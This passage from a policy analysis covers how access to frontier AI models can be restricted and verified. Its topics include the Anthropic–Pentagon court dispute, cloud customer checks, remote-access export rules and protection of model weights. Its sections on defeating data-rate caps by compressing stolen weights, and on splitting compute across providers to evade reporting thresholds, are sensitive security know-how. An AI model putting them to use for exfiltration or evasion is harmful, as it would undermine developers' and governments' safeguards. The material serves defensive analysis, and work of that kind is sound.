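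The appeals ruling left the California one in place because the two courts were reviewing different designations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

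### The government's case

The government's best argument concerns control during an operation. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two bans. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operational decisions beyond those usage limits. Still, an officer with minutes to act could hardly wait for a company to approve an exception. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said the military needs "full access" to any model it builds into sensitive systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

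Accountability is another part of the argument. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a chief executive's view of what counts as mass surveillance. The appeals majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". If every supplier added its own limits to those in the law, the military would have to track different rules for each model.

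The government also doubted that testing could establish what a model would do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". This is a reasonable worry, but it applies to relying on any company's model in a war, and the department was willing to use models from Anthropic's competitors.

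The department's conduct weakens its claim that Anthropic was a danger. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Officials also kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos. The department could simply have stopped buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch to another supplier.

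None of these arguments is a strong objection to checking afterwards. A commander can act without asking anyone's permission and still keep records for an inspector to read a month later. Anthropic's contract apparently did not provide for such an inspection, so the two sides argued about a veto while there was no way to verify compliance with either ban.

### OpenAI's "safety layer"

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement allegedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. He was writing about a competitor that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguard works.

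Like OpenAI's layer, the monitor on Claude Gov was a technical safeguard, but it gave Anthropic no evidence that its limits were respected, because the scores stayed with the customer and the monitor could not intervene. To judge whether OpenAI's layer does more, an assessor would need to know whether it can block requests or only record them, who can change its settings, and whether anyone outside the military sees the results. If it can block requests, it raises the objection the government made to Claude, that it could stop a task in the middle of an operation. If it only records them and OpenAI can't see the records, OpenAI is no more able than Anthropic was to say that the military respects a limit.

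### The ban on Claude as a restriction of its own

After excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon had to enforce an access restriction through its own supply chain. On 5 March its chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts. This flow-down term works in the opposite direction from a developer's, because the customer binds its suppliers. Mayer Brown warned that defence contractors might hear of the ban from their prime contractors as well as from the government.

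Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, but the government later conceded that no statute allowed this. Its lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would let a contractor use Claude for other customers, and to write software for a national security system, as long as Anthropic was not formally a subcontractor. The law firm Wiley listed these assurances in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

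A contractor could therefore deliver software that Claude had written without breaching that designation, but might breach it by delivering a system that contains a small Claude-based search tool. The contractor may not know which model such a tool uses, since the tool's maker can switch models without telling anyone. The Pentagon would have to rely on statements from companies several contracts away, as Anthropic does with its ownership rule.

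Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether as a precaution. After the appeals ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to do so, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade group the Computer and Communications Industry Association, criticised the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty. A contractual restriction can therefore stop uses it was never meant to cover, and it can also miss some of the uses it was meant to stop.

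### Codes, shared logs and cleared auditors

Developers could see further down the chain without learning every user's name. Suppose the software firm gave each of its customers a random code that only the firm could match to a name, and the contractor became customer 4821. The firm would attach the code to every request it sent to AWS, and AWS would pass it on to Anthropic. Anthropic could then see that customer 4821 accounted for half the firm's traffic, and ask the firm to investigate or suspend that customer without cutting off the others.

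The firm could cheat by putting ten customers under one code or by splitting one customer across ten codes. An auditor could catch this by comparing a sample of codes with the firm's invoices. A relay would invent codes, so this remedy works only for companies that are trying to comply. A user would also have a different code at each reseller, so a distiller could still hide by splitting its traffic among them. Giving each customer a single code for all resellers would solve that, but it would also let companies track the customer everywhere.

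Codes show how much each customer uses a model, but not what they use it for. The company that stores the text could search it to find out. If Anthropic learned to recognise a new distillation campaign, it could send the pattern to AWS, which would search its stored Fable traffic and return the codes of the matching accounts, so Anthropic would not have to read anyone's prompts. The search would miss any model or customer whose text AWS doesn't keep.

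Both companies should also keep their own count of requests for each code. If AWS billed the software firm for 900,000 requests in a month and the firm's log showed 700,000, someone would have to explain the other 200,000. A comparison like this might have exposed the use of Mythos through the vendor's environment, if the vendor had counted its approved testers' requests.

Military use needs a different arrangement, because the department will not send its logs to a supplier. Independent auditors with security clearance could inspect a sample of the prompts and risk scores on the military's own network. They would tell the developer only whether they had found either of the banned uses. They would have no power to interrupt an operation, which would answer the government's objection to a private veto.

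An audit firm could presumably get a Top Secret facility clearance, as Anthropic did after 18 months of vetting. Its auditors would have more trouble deciding what counts as a violation. They couldn't tell from a prompt to rank a list of vehicles whether a person or a machine will decide to fire on one of them. They would need to see the weapon system and its procedures as well as the log, and the people running the most secret programmes might refuse to let them in.

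An auditor also needs a rule to audit against. If a contract permits all lawful uses, the only thing to verify is whether the military obeyed the law. The government already has inspectors for that, but they have no duty to tell the developer what they find.

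## Customer checks for rented computing power

A contract does not stop someone who has stolen a model's weights or distilled the model into one of their own, because that person no longer needs the developer or its resellers. They still need computers, though, and AI chips are expensive enough that many organisations rent them from a cloud provider. That provider may then be the only company left that can ask who the customer is.

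Running one copy of a large model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it could run one copy for a limited number of users. Training a comparable model from scratch takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. Checks on large rentals might therefore expose a laboratory training a rival model, or a company serving a stolen one to millions of people, but they would probably miss a few attackers running one copy for themselves.

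### What a provider sees without reading the data

When a company in Singapore rents 2,000 chips for a month, the provider knows the name on the account, who pays, which chips the company has and for how many hours. It can also measure how much electricity the machines draw, how much data they send and receive, and which internet addresses they communicate with. These usage records are fairly trustworthy because the provider bills from them. The customer's name is less trustworthy because the provider gets paid whether or not the name is right.

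The provider can guess the type of work from chip use and network traffic. Training usually keeps all the chips busy day and night, and they exchange far more data with each other than with the outside world. When a model serves the public, traffic rises and falls with the time of day where its users are. But a large scientific simulation can look much like training, and the provider can't tell from either pattern whether the weights are the customer's own, stolen, or distilled from another model. The provider also can't see whether the customer is working for somebody else.

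### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), was mainly a response to hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. Companies commenting on an earlier notice had said that providers normally asked for an email address and a payment method, but that the other data they collected varied.

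The rule would have covered any foreign person who opened or kept an account for rented computing infrastructure. Providers would have had to keep records of their customer checks. Commerce could have exempted a provider that followed good security practices, and could have banned or restricted accounts linked to a foreign person or country with a record of abuse.

The proposal would also have required American providers to make every foreign company that resold their machines verify its own customers. This is a flow-down term required by law, and it has the same weakness as other such terms, because the provider would depend on resellers to carry out checks that might drive customers away.

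Providers would also have had to report to Commerce when they knew that a deal could allow a foreign person to train a large AI model that might help with malicious hacking. The report would have included at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign resellers would have reported to the provider, which would have passed their reports on to Commerce. Because the requirement depended on what the provider knew, a provider that never asked what its customers were doing might have had little to report.

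Some commenters expected capable attackers to get around the identity checks, and others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Both objections are plausible, but the checks would still have given investigators a name to start from if the customer was careless, or payment records and documents to follow if the customer had hidden their identity.

The proposal seems never to have become a final rule. Its identity checks for direct customers came from a 2021 executive order, but the reseller duties and training reports came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*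 (2026). This suggests that providers were not already required to report it. As with a reseller's duty to report violations, a lack of reports from a provider might only mean that nobody had looked for misuse.

### The case for checking customers

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued for a broader scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Its main argument is that rented computing power is easier to control than chips. A seller can't take back a chip it has sold, but a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. A government could therefore let a foreign university rent 50 chips but stop a military laboratory from renting 5,000, instead of banning sales to a whole country.

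The Centre also expected the scheme to warn governments of sudden advances in AI. It proposed a threshold that would change over time and exempt most customers, clear rules on keeping records and reporting high-risk customers, and enough government staff to run the scheme. It wanted other countries to adopt compatible rules, since a customer refused in the United States could otherwise try a provider abroad.

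The scheme would reveal little about companies that own their chips. Honest customers would lose some privacy, although a provider could do most of the checks with records it already has. Whether the scheme worked would depend heavily on where the government set the threshold.

### Working out a threshold

The size of a training run is usually measured in operations, the individual calculations that the chips carry out:

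operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work actually achieves. For 10,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 30 days (2,592,000 seconds), the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵

Biden's 2023 order used an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which this cluster would take about 290 days to reach.

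The provider knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the rental period, but may not know the utilisation. The total would be about 5 × 10²⁴ operations at 20% utilisation and about 1.6 × 10²⁵ at 60%, so without knowing the utilisation, the provider could not tell whether the customer had crossed a threshold of 10²⁵. Providers could be required to assume 100%. That would flag every run over the threshold, but also some customers who had performed less than half that many operations.

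Distillation could escape any threshold of this size. MiniMax, by Anthropic's count, made over 13 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, that would be 13 billion tokens of training data. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass over this data with an existing model of 100 billion weights would take:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.3 × 10¹⁰ = 7.8 × 10²¹

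This is about 1,300 times smaller than the 30-day run. A hundred of the same chips could finish it in a little over two days. The laboratory would first have needed a good model to train further, and building that model might well cross the threshold. But the provider would report an ordinary large training run, with no sign of Claude's answers.

### Splitting the work

If a customer rents 1,000 chips from each of ten providers for the same 30 days, each provider sees about 10²⁴ operations. If the reporting threshold is 10²⁵, none of them has to report anything, although the customer's total exceeds it.

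Splitting a single training run across several providers is difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, and connections between companies are much slower than those inside a building. The chips would probably sit idle more often as a result. Other work is easy to split. For example, a company that serves a stolen model to the public can run separate copies with ten providers, since the copies never need to communicate.

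Providers could report every customer's use to a central body, which would add up the totals. The body would need reliable ownership checks to recognise, for example, that a firm in Dublin and a firm in Singapore had the same parent. It would also hold a list of which laboratory was training what size of model, when, and on whose machines, so a single leak could expose the whole industry. A competitor could use the list to guess release dates, and a cloud provider could use it to see which customers had no other supplier.

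Setting a minimum level of use for reporting would limit what the central body collects. If providers reported only customers who used more than 10²⁴ operations a month, a customer would need more than ten providers to exceed 10²⁵ a month without appearing in any report. With a minimum of 10²³, the customer would need more than 100 providers, but providers would also have to report anyone who rented 100 chips for a month, including many university departments and start-ups.

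Providers could also calculate a total without disclosing their own figures. The first provider adds a secret random number to its figure and passes the sum to the next, which adds its own figure and passes the result on. When the sum comes back, the first provider subtracts the random number and announces the total. This hides each provider's figure unless the providers before and after it share the sums they sent and received. But every participant has to know which customer the total is for, and for some laboratories that is already sensitive.

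### Whether remote access is an export

US export law requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, but for years it did not clearly require one to let a Chinese company use the same chips over the internet. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions on cloud computing from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

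In 2009 BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer uses its machines to create controlled technology and then downloads it. In 2011 it applied the same reasoning to conclude that the provider doesn't need deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' data. In 2014 BIS added that letting someone use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, as long as they can't download it.

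The 2014 opinion is the closest match to how most people use Claude, since they send it requests but never receive the weights. The June 2026 order to Anthropic seemed to reflect the opposite view. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, the order applied to transmitting or releasing the models, which it described as moving them abroad by any means. According to the brief, it is unclear whether this included use over the internet, and whether existing law would allow the order to cover such use. Anthropic evidently assumed that the order did cover it, because the company shut off access for users and not just transfers of the weights. However, a company threatened with criminal penalties and given 90 minutes would probably have done the same even if it doubted the legal argument.

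The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular activity. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip firms about specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes restricting a product for every foreign national as unprecedented. The letter relied on rules about military intelligence users, as IAPS notes, so it did not create a general category of controlled AI models or specify which part of a model it covered.

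Legion LegalTech's lawsuit might have led a court to decide the question, but the government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which probably left little to annul. The advisory opinions don't settle it either because, as Latham & Watkins points out, they depend on particular facts and were never meant to cover every kind of cloud computing.

### Renting chips abroad

The same gap in the law led to a large chip-rental business. Data centres in parts of Southeast Asia and the Middle East bought advanced American chips and sold remote access to companies in China. This was generally lawful, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), because nobody exported the chips to China. It could still be illegal if the customer received controlled technology or if Americans supported certain forbidden activities.

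IAPS cites reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would increase its access to advanced computing power by about 60% in 2026. If that is right, Chinese companies could gain much of the computing power that the chip controls were meant to deny them without breaching those controls, so customs records would show no violation.

The US has also eased its rules on some direct sales. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) has reviewed applications to sell chips such as the H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial, provided the seller meets certain conditions.

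*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November, restricts some rentals of computing power. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If an overseas data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator may need a licence even though the chips have not moved.

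BIS thus attached a condition to the chips, so it did not have to declare remote access itself an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule narrows the earlier opinions without overturning them. The rule does not seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, since nobody exports them.

The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's rating is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The chip in the earlier example would score 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, about the same as an H100 or H200, so the limit is roughly 750 such chips. A company with that many would need 400 days to do what 10,000 chips do in 30.

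This is a better design than a threshold in operations, because a data centre can count the chips it rents out without knowing how heavily customers use them. The rule also treats "linked data centres", which share work and data as a single system, as one data centre, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a customer between two of its connected buildings. It's less clear how the rule treats a customer who rents from several unconnected companies, though this would be hard to do at a large scale. If the limit applies to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, they would have to spread 670,000 H100s over almost 900 unlinked data centres.

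Data centres and chip exporters must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries. An auditor could sample the files from these checks, much as for Anthropic's ownership rule. The files would have the same weakness, because a customer in Singapore could rent chips and pass on the access without disclosing it. The rule for data centres and exporters also covers indirect access, but only if they have "knowledge" of it.

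An exemption for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, is harder to verify. A company like ByteDance trains both recommenders and language models, and the provider sees only thousands of busy chips in either case. A provider relying on the exemption would have to trust the customer's description or get some evidence of what the machines are running.

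Data centres that already supplied Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Freshfields and Wiley describe such services as generally allowed before the rule. But Morrison Foerster warns that BIS has made "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments, so the government may not accept that some operators' earlier services were legal.

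### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may give BIS direct authority over remote access. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, argues that foreign adversaries shouldn't be able to use over the internet chips that they are barred from acquiring physically.

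The dispute is mostly about how much else the law would cover. The definition in the U.S. House's *Remote Access Security Act* is much broader than the one in Senate bill S. 3519, as IAPS describes it.

| | House text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea |
| What they use | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which names sensitive goods and technology |
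| How | Any network connection | Rented infrastructure only |

The House text applies only where the commerce secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so the government would largely control this limit. The text also covers merely negligent access, without lowering the standard of proof for crimes. A data-centre operator that failed to ask obvious questions might therefore find it harder to defend itself than under the November rule.

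IAPS considers the Senate bill too narrow because it would cover a Chinese company that rents bare machines to train a model, but not the same company using a managed service where the provider supplies the training software. IAPS recommends adding such services while still limiting the bill to items on the control list. This would also help with verification, because a provider that runs the training software can log the model's size and the amount of data, whereas one that rents out bare machines may see little beyond power and traffic.

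Finished software is the most contentious part. The House definition appears to include it, which could let BIS control who uses an American AI model through an API. IAPS warns against giving the government sweeping power over ordinary software services. But it also suggests Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not do about AI models, so that the government relies less on laws poorly suited to them, like the ones it used in June.

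The Senate bill was in the Banking Committee for most of 2026. On 3 December its chairman, Tim Scott, signalled support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott approved adding three of them to the annual defence bill. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, includes remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced S. 3519 with Ron Wyden. Neither report says how that language defines remote access.

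The annual defence bill is a more promising route than a separate vote because Congress has passed that bill every year for more than 50 years. Under either version of the Remote Access Security Act, BIS would still have to write regulations setting out which customers and services need a licence.

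## Keeping control of the weights

Customer checks at a cloud provider may stop a thief from renting chips to run a stolen model, but they can't stop a thief who owns a server. Developers therefore try to keep outsiders from getting a copy of the weights.

If someone copies the weights of Mythos 5 and runs them on his own server, Anthropic can't monitor his use or cut off his access. He can also train the model further, which may remove the refusals that Anthropic trained into it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) warned that a thief could remove a model's safety training.

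Someone who stole the weights would still need chips and some knowledge of how the model's parts fit together (its architecture). RAND, an American research organisation, thought in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. It put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. Distillation also avoids most of the training cost, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that the copy usually performs much worse than the original.

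### How developers protect the weights

A developer can start by keeping few copies and recording where each one is, because one forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine defeats the security around the others. In 2025, Thiergart said that some laboratories still kept weights on researchers' own computers. Selling a model through other companies also creates more copies, so an assessor who inspected only Anthropic's machines would miss the copies of Claude at AWS.

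Encryption makes a stolen disk useless to anyone without the key. But chips need the decrypted weights to run the model, so an attacker inside a running machine may be able to read them. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the processor. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reported that it still had gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor for part of the protection, and chip makers don't promise protection against physical attacks.

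Many employees have legitimate reasons to work with the weights. A two-person rule requires a colleague to approve each access, which stops a lone thief and leaves a record naming both people. The rule fails if the two conspire or if the colleague approves every request. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

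Developers can also restrict the machines to approved software. Researchers then use the weights through a program that returns results but doesn't give access to the file. An intruder who steals a researcher's password can ask the model questions, but still has to find a way to copy the weights.

The last barrier limits how much data can leave. It relies on the weights being far larger than most things hackers steal.

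### The arithmetic of a data cap

At one byte per weight, the trillion-weight model described earlier takes up one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). If the machines that hold it can send out only one gigabyte a day, stealing a full copy takes at least 1,000 days. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states the underlying principle that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. A cap built into the hardware works even when nobody has noticed the intruder.

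Compression weakens the cap because a thief can shrink the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to run them cheaply, but they need the result to work straight away, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues estimate that this would let a thief shrink models by a factor of 16 to 100.

Those factors are relative to weights stored at 16 bits each. The trillion-weight model already uses 8 bits, so it would shrink to an eighth of its size at the lower factor and a fiftieth at the higher one. The last column uses an illustrative assumption from Brown and colleagues that the developer has a 0.1% chance each day of noticing the theft.

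| Bits per weight | Size of a full copy | Days at 1 GB a day | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 125 GB | 125 | 88% |
| 0.16 | 20 GB | 20 | 98% |

The experiments support the middle row better than the bottom one. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to slightly over one bit per weight and then retrained it. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. But the score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per weight, although it got only a twentieth as much retraining. The evidence for the most extreme compression is mainly that the compressed numbers stayed close to the originals, which doesn't establish that the model would still work well. A developer should probably plan for months rather than years, but the 20-day estimate is speculative.

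A cap this tight would also make a popular service impossible. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that comes to three terabytes a day, as much data as three full copies of the model. A cap of one gigabyte would allow only about 33,000 users. That cap could suit a model that the developer uses internally, or one like Mythos that only approved organisations can use, but not Fable 5.

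Developers can tighten the cap somewhat by compressing the text they send, since text generally compresses better than weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that they also recompute a sample of the model's answers to check that outgoing data consists of those answers. Very slow leaks may escape such checks, according to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026). RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal service, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm legitimate use.

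A network cap does not stop an insider from carrying the weights out of the building on a one-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket. Brown and colleagues do not include this kind of theft in their calculations. A cap also does little to protect secrets that are much smaller than the weights, such as a better training method. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that an employee could reveal some of these in a short conversation.

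A hardware cap is easy for an assessor to test. If the limit is one gigabyte a day, the assessor can try to send two gigabytes of random numbers and see whether the second one gets out. The assessor also has to check for other cables that could carry data out without passing through the cap.

### RAND's five security levels

A developer might protect its weights well against ordinary criminals and still have little chance against a foreign intelligence service. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker a system could probably stop. The proposal drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies.

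| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, records of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, restricted interfaces, expert break-in tests |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
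| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND intended the measures as a starting point, not a standard for certifying companies. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required but disagreed more about the higher levels. A few thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time.

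The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since tried to make SL5 possible. Its March 2026 draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, keeps the weights in enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave, and larger transfers must go on encrypted drives. The draft also requires regular attempts to get data out. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though according to the acknowledgements this doesn't imply endorsement. The group wants laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and it concentrates on buildings and chips because those take years to change.

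Others have built on the levels. In July 2026 RAND published a similar five-level scheme for research secrets, and IFP, a Washington think tank, has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), now defunct, controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Companies based in certain allied countries could hold such weights abroad without a separate licence if they stored them in a facility that met listed security guidelines. An inspector could have checked whether the facility met those guidelines.

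### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promise

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted protections against "sophisticated non-state attackers". It listed more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to the weights, machines that run only approved programs, and preliminary limits on outgoing data. Anthropic expected these limits to tighten over time until a theft would be very difficult to complete before anyone noticed, so they evidently weren't that tight at release.

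Anthropic's policy for this standard covers criminals, corporate spies, ordinary employees and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes the attackers that many governments worry about most, sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. Anthropic could therefore lose the weights to a foreign intelligence service without breaking its promise.

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's scale and recommends roughly SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for outside auditors to check the company's security controls regularly. Both frameworks describe what the companies should do once a model reaches some threshold, not what they have already done.

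Outsiders have published little to confirm this. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention an outside test of its security controls. The accountants' reports it offers customers may cover some of the same controls, such as who can log in, but they don't assess how well the company could resist a particular kind of attacker. The US government's testers who praised Fable 5's safeguards were examining misuse by people with ordinary access to the model, not theft of the weights.

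In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading laboratories were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. She said that no laboratory stated its level publicly. Her estimate is some evidence because she works closely with the companies, but it is now 18 months old.

### Why a quiet year proves little

A developer's truthful report that it has never detected a theft of its model weights is only as reassuring as the developer's ability to detect one. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and a spy agency would have good reason to use a stolen model quietly.

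Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that someone stole a company's weights last year. If the company would have noticed half of all thefts, a year without an alarm lowers the estimate to about 5%. If it would have noticed only one theft in ten, the estimate falls only to about 9%.

The known leaks give a misleading picture for the same reason. RAND counted one clear case of a leading model leaking, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Both became known because somebody posted the weights publicly, so the count could be missing thefts where the thief kept the copy private.

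### Break-in tests and audits

A developer can measure its chances of noticing a theft by paying experts to attempt one. It could plant a worthless file the same size as the weights, protect it the same way, and let the experts try to steal it. For SL3, RAND recommends using an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code, and having that team also test what an insider could do.

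A successful theft in such a test proves that the controls can fail, but an unsuccessful one is harder to interpret. A security team that caught all 20 attempts could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. Real attackers may also differ from the testers. The SL5 draft describes a hypothetical operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, which no company can hire for a test.

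An independent audit examines whether staff followed the rules between tests. The auditor could search the company's storage for copies of the weights that its inventory doesn't list, check that two people approved each access, and compare the data that left the building with the answers that customers received. The auditor could miss a theft if the intruder altered the logs, so RAND recommends protecting the logs in hardware at SL4.

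Testing and auditing work best together, because an audit can't establish that the rules would stop a capable attacker, and a test gives little evidence of how carefully staff behave during the rest of the year.

### The Fireworks break-ins

Companies sometimes disclose a breach themselves. The clearest recent case involving weights is at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that customises and runs models for other businesses. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals broke in twice in October 2026. The second time, they got in through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

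Fireworks' first notice, on 9 October, reported no sign that the intruders had reached account or model data. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese site DoNews, reports that a second notice, on 9 November, disclosed that they had reached a few customers' unfinished model weights. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists weights among the affected data, while Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". None of these reports establishes that the intruders took a complete, working model. The intruders apparently wanted access keys to resell, so they may not have cared about the weights.

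The first notice may well have been accurate, since the second break-in came two weeks after it. But customers who relied on disclosure had to wait. Notion, which makes workplace software, first heard from Fireworks on 2 November. It learned only on 6 November, almost two weeks after the second break-in, that the intruders might have accessed customer data.

The Fireworks customers lost control of their data through their supplier's supplier, much as Anthropic lost control of Mythos Preview through a contractor. However, no leading laboratory's best model was stolen in the Fireworks case, and the 2026 accusations against Chinese laboratories mostly concern distillation, which does not require stealing a file.

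Like a developer's other self-reports, disclosures are better evidence that a breach happened than that no others did.

### Markers that identify a stolen copy

A developer can also mark each copy of the weights so that it can recognise them if they turn up elsewhere. It makes tiny changes to some of the weights, in a secret pattern that encodes an identifier. The copies at AWS and Google get different identifiers, so the developer could tell which one a stolen file came from.

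Brown and colleagues tested a marker that records when and where the developer made a copy of the weights. Adding it to one layer of a small model took a tenth of a second. They then trained the model further, as a thief might, and could still read the marker in full. They did not test whether someone could remove it deliberately. Severe compression also changes the weights, so the marker would have to survive that too.

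After a Mistral model leaked in 2024, the company's chief executive said that the leaked copy was watermarked and that an employee of an early customer had released it.

The developer needs the stolen weights to read the marker. If the thief publishes them, or police seize his server, the marker can be close to conclusive. If he sells access over the internet, investigators see only the model's answers and have to rely on fingerprinting instead, with the same doubts as in testing relays. If he keeps the model for his own use, the marker will probably never be found.

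### Published weights

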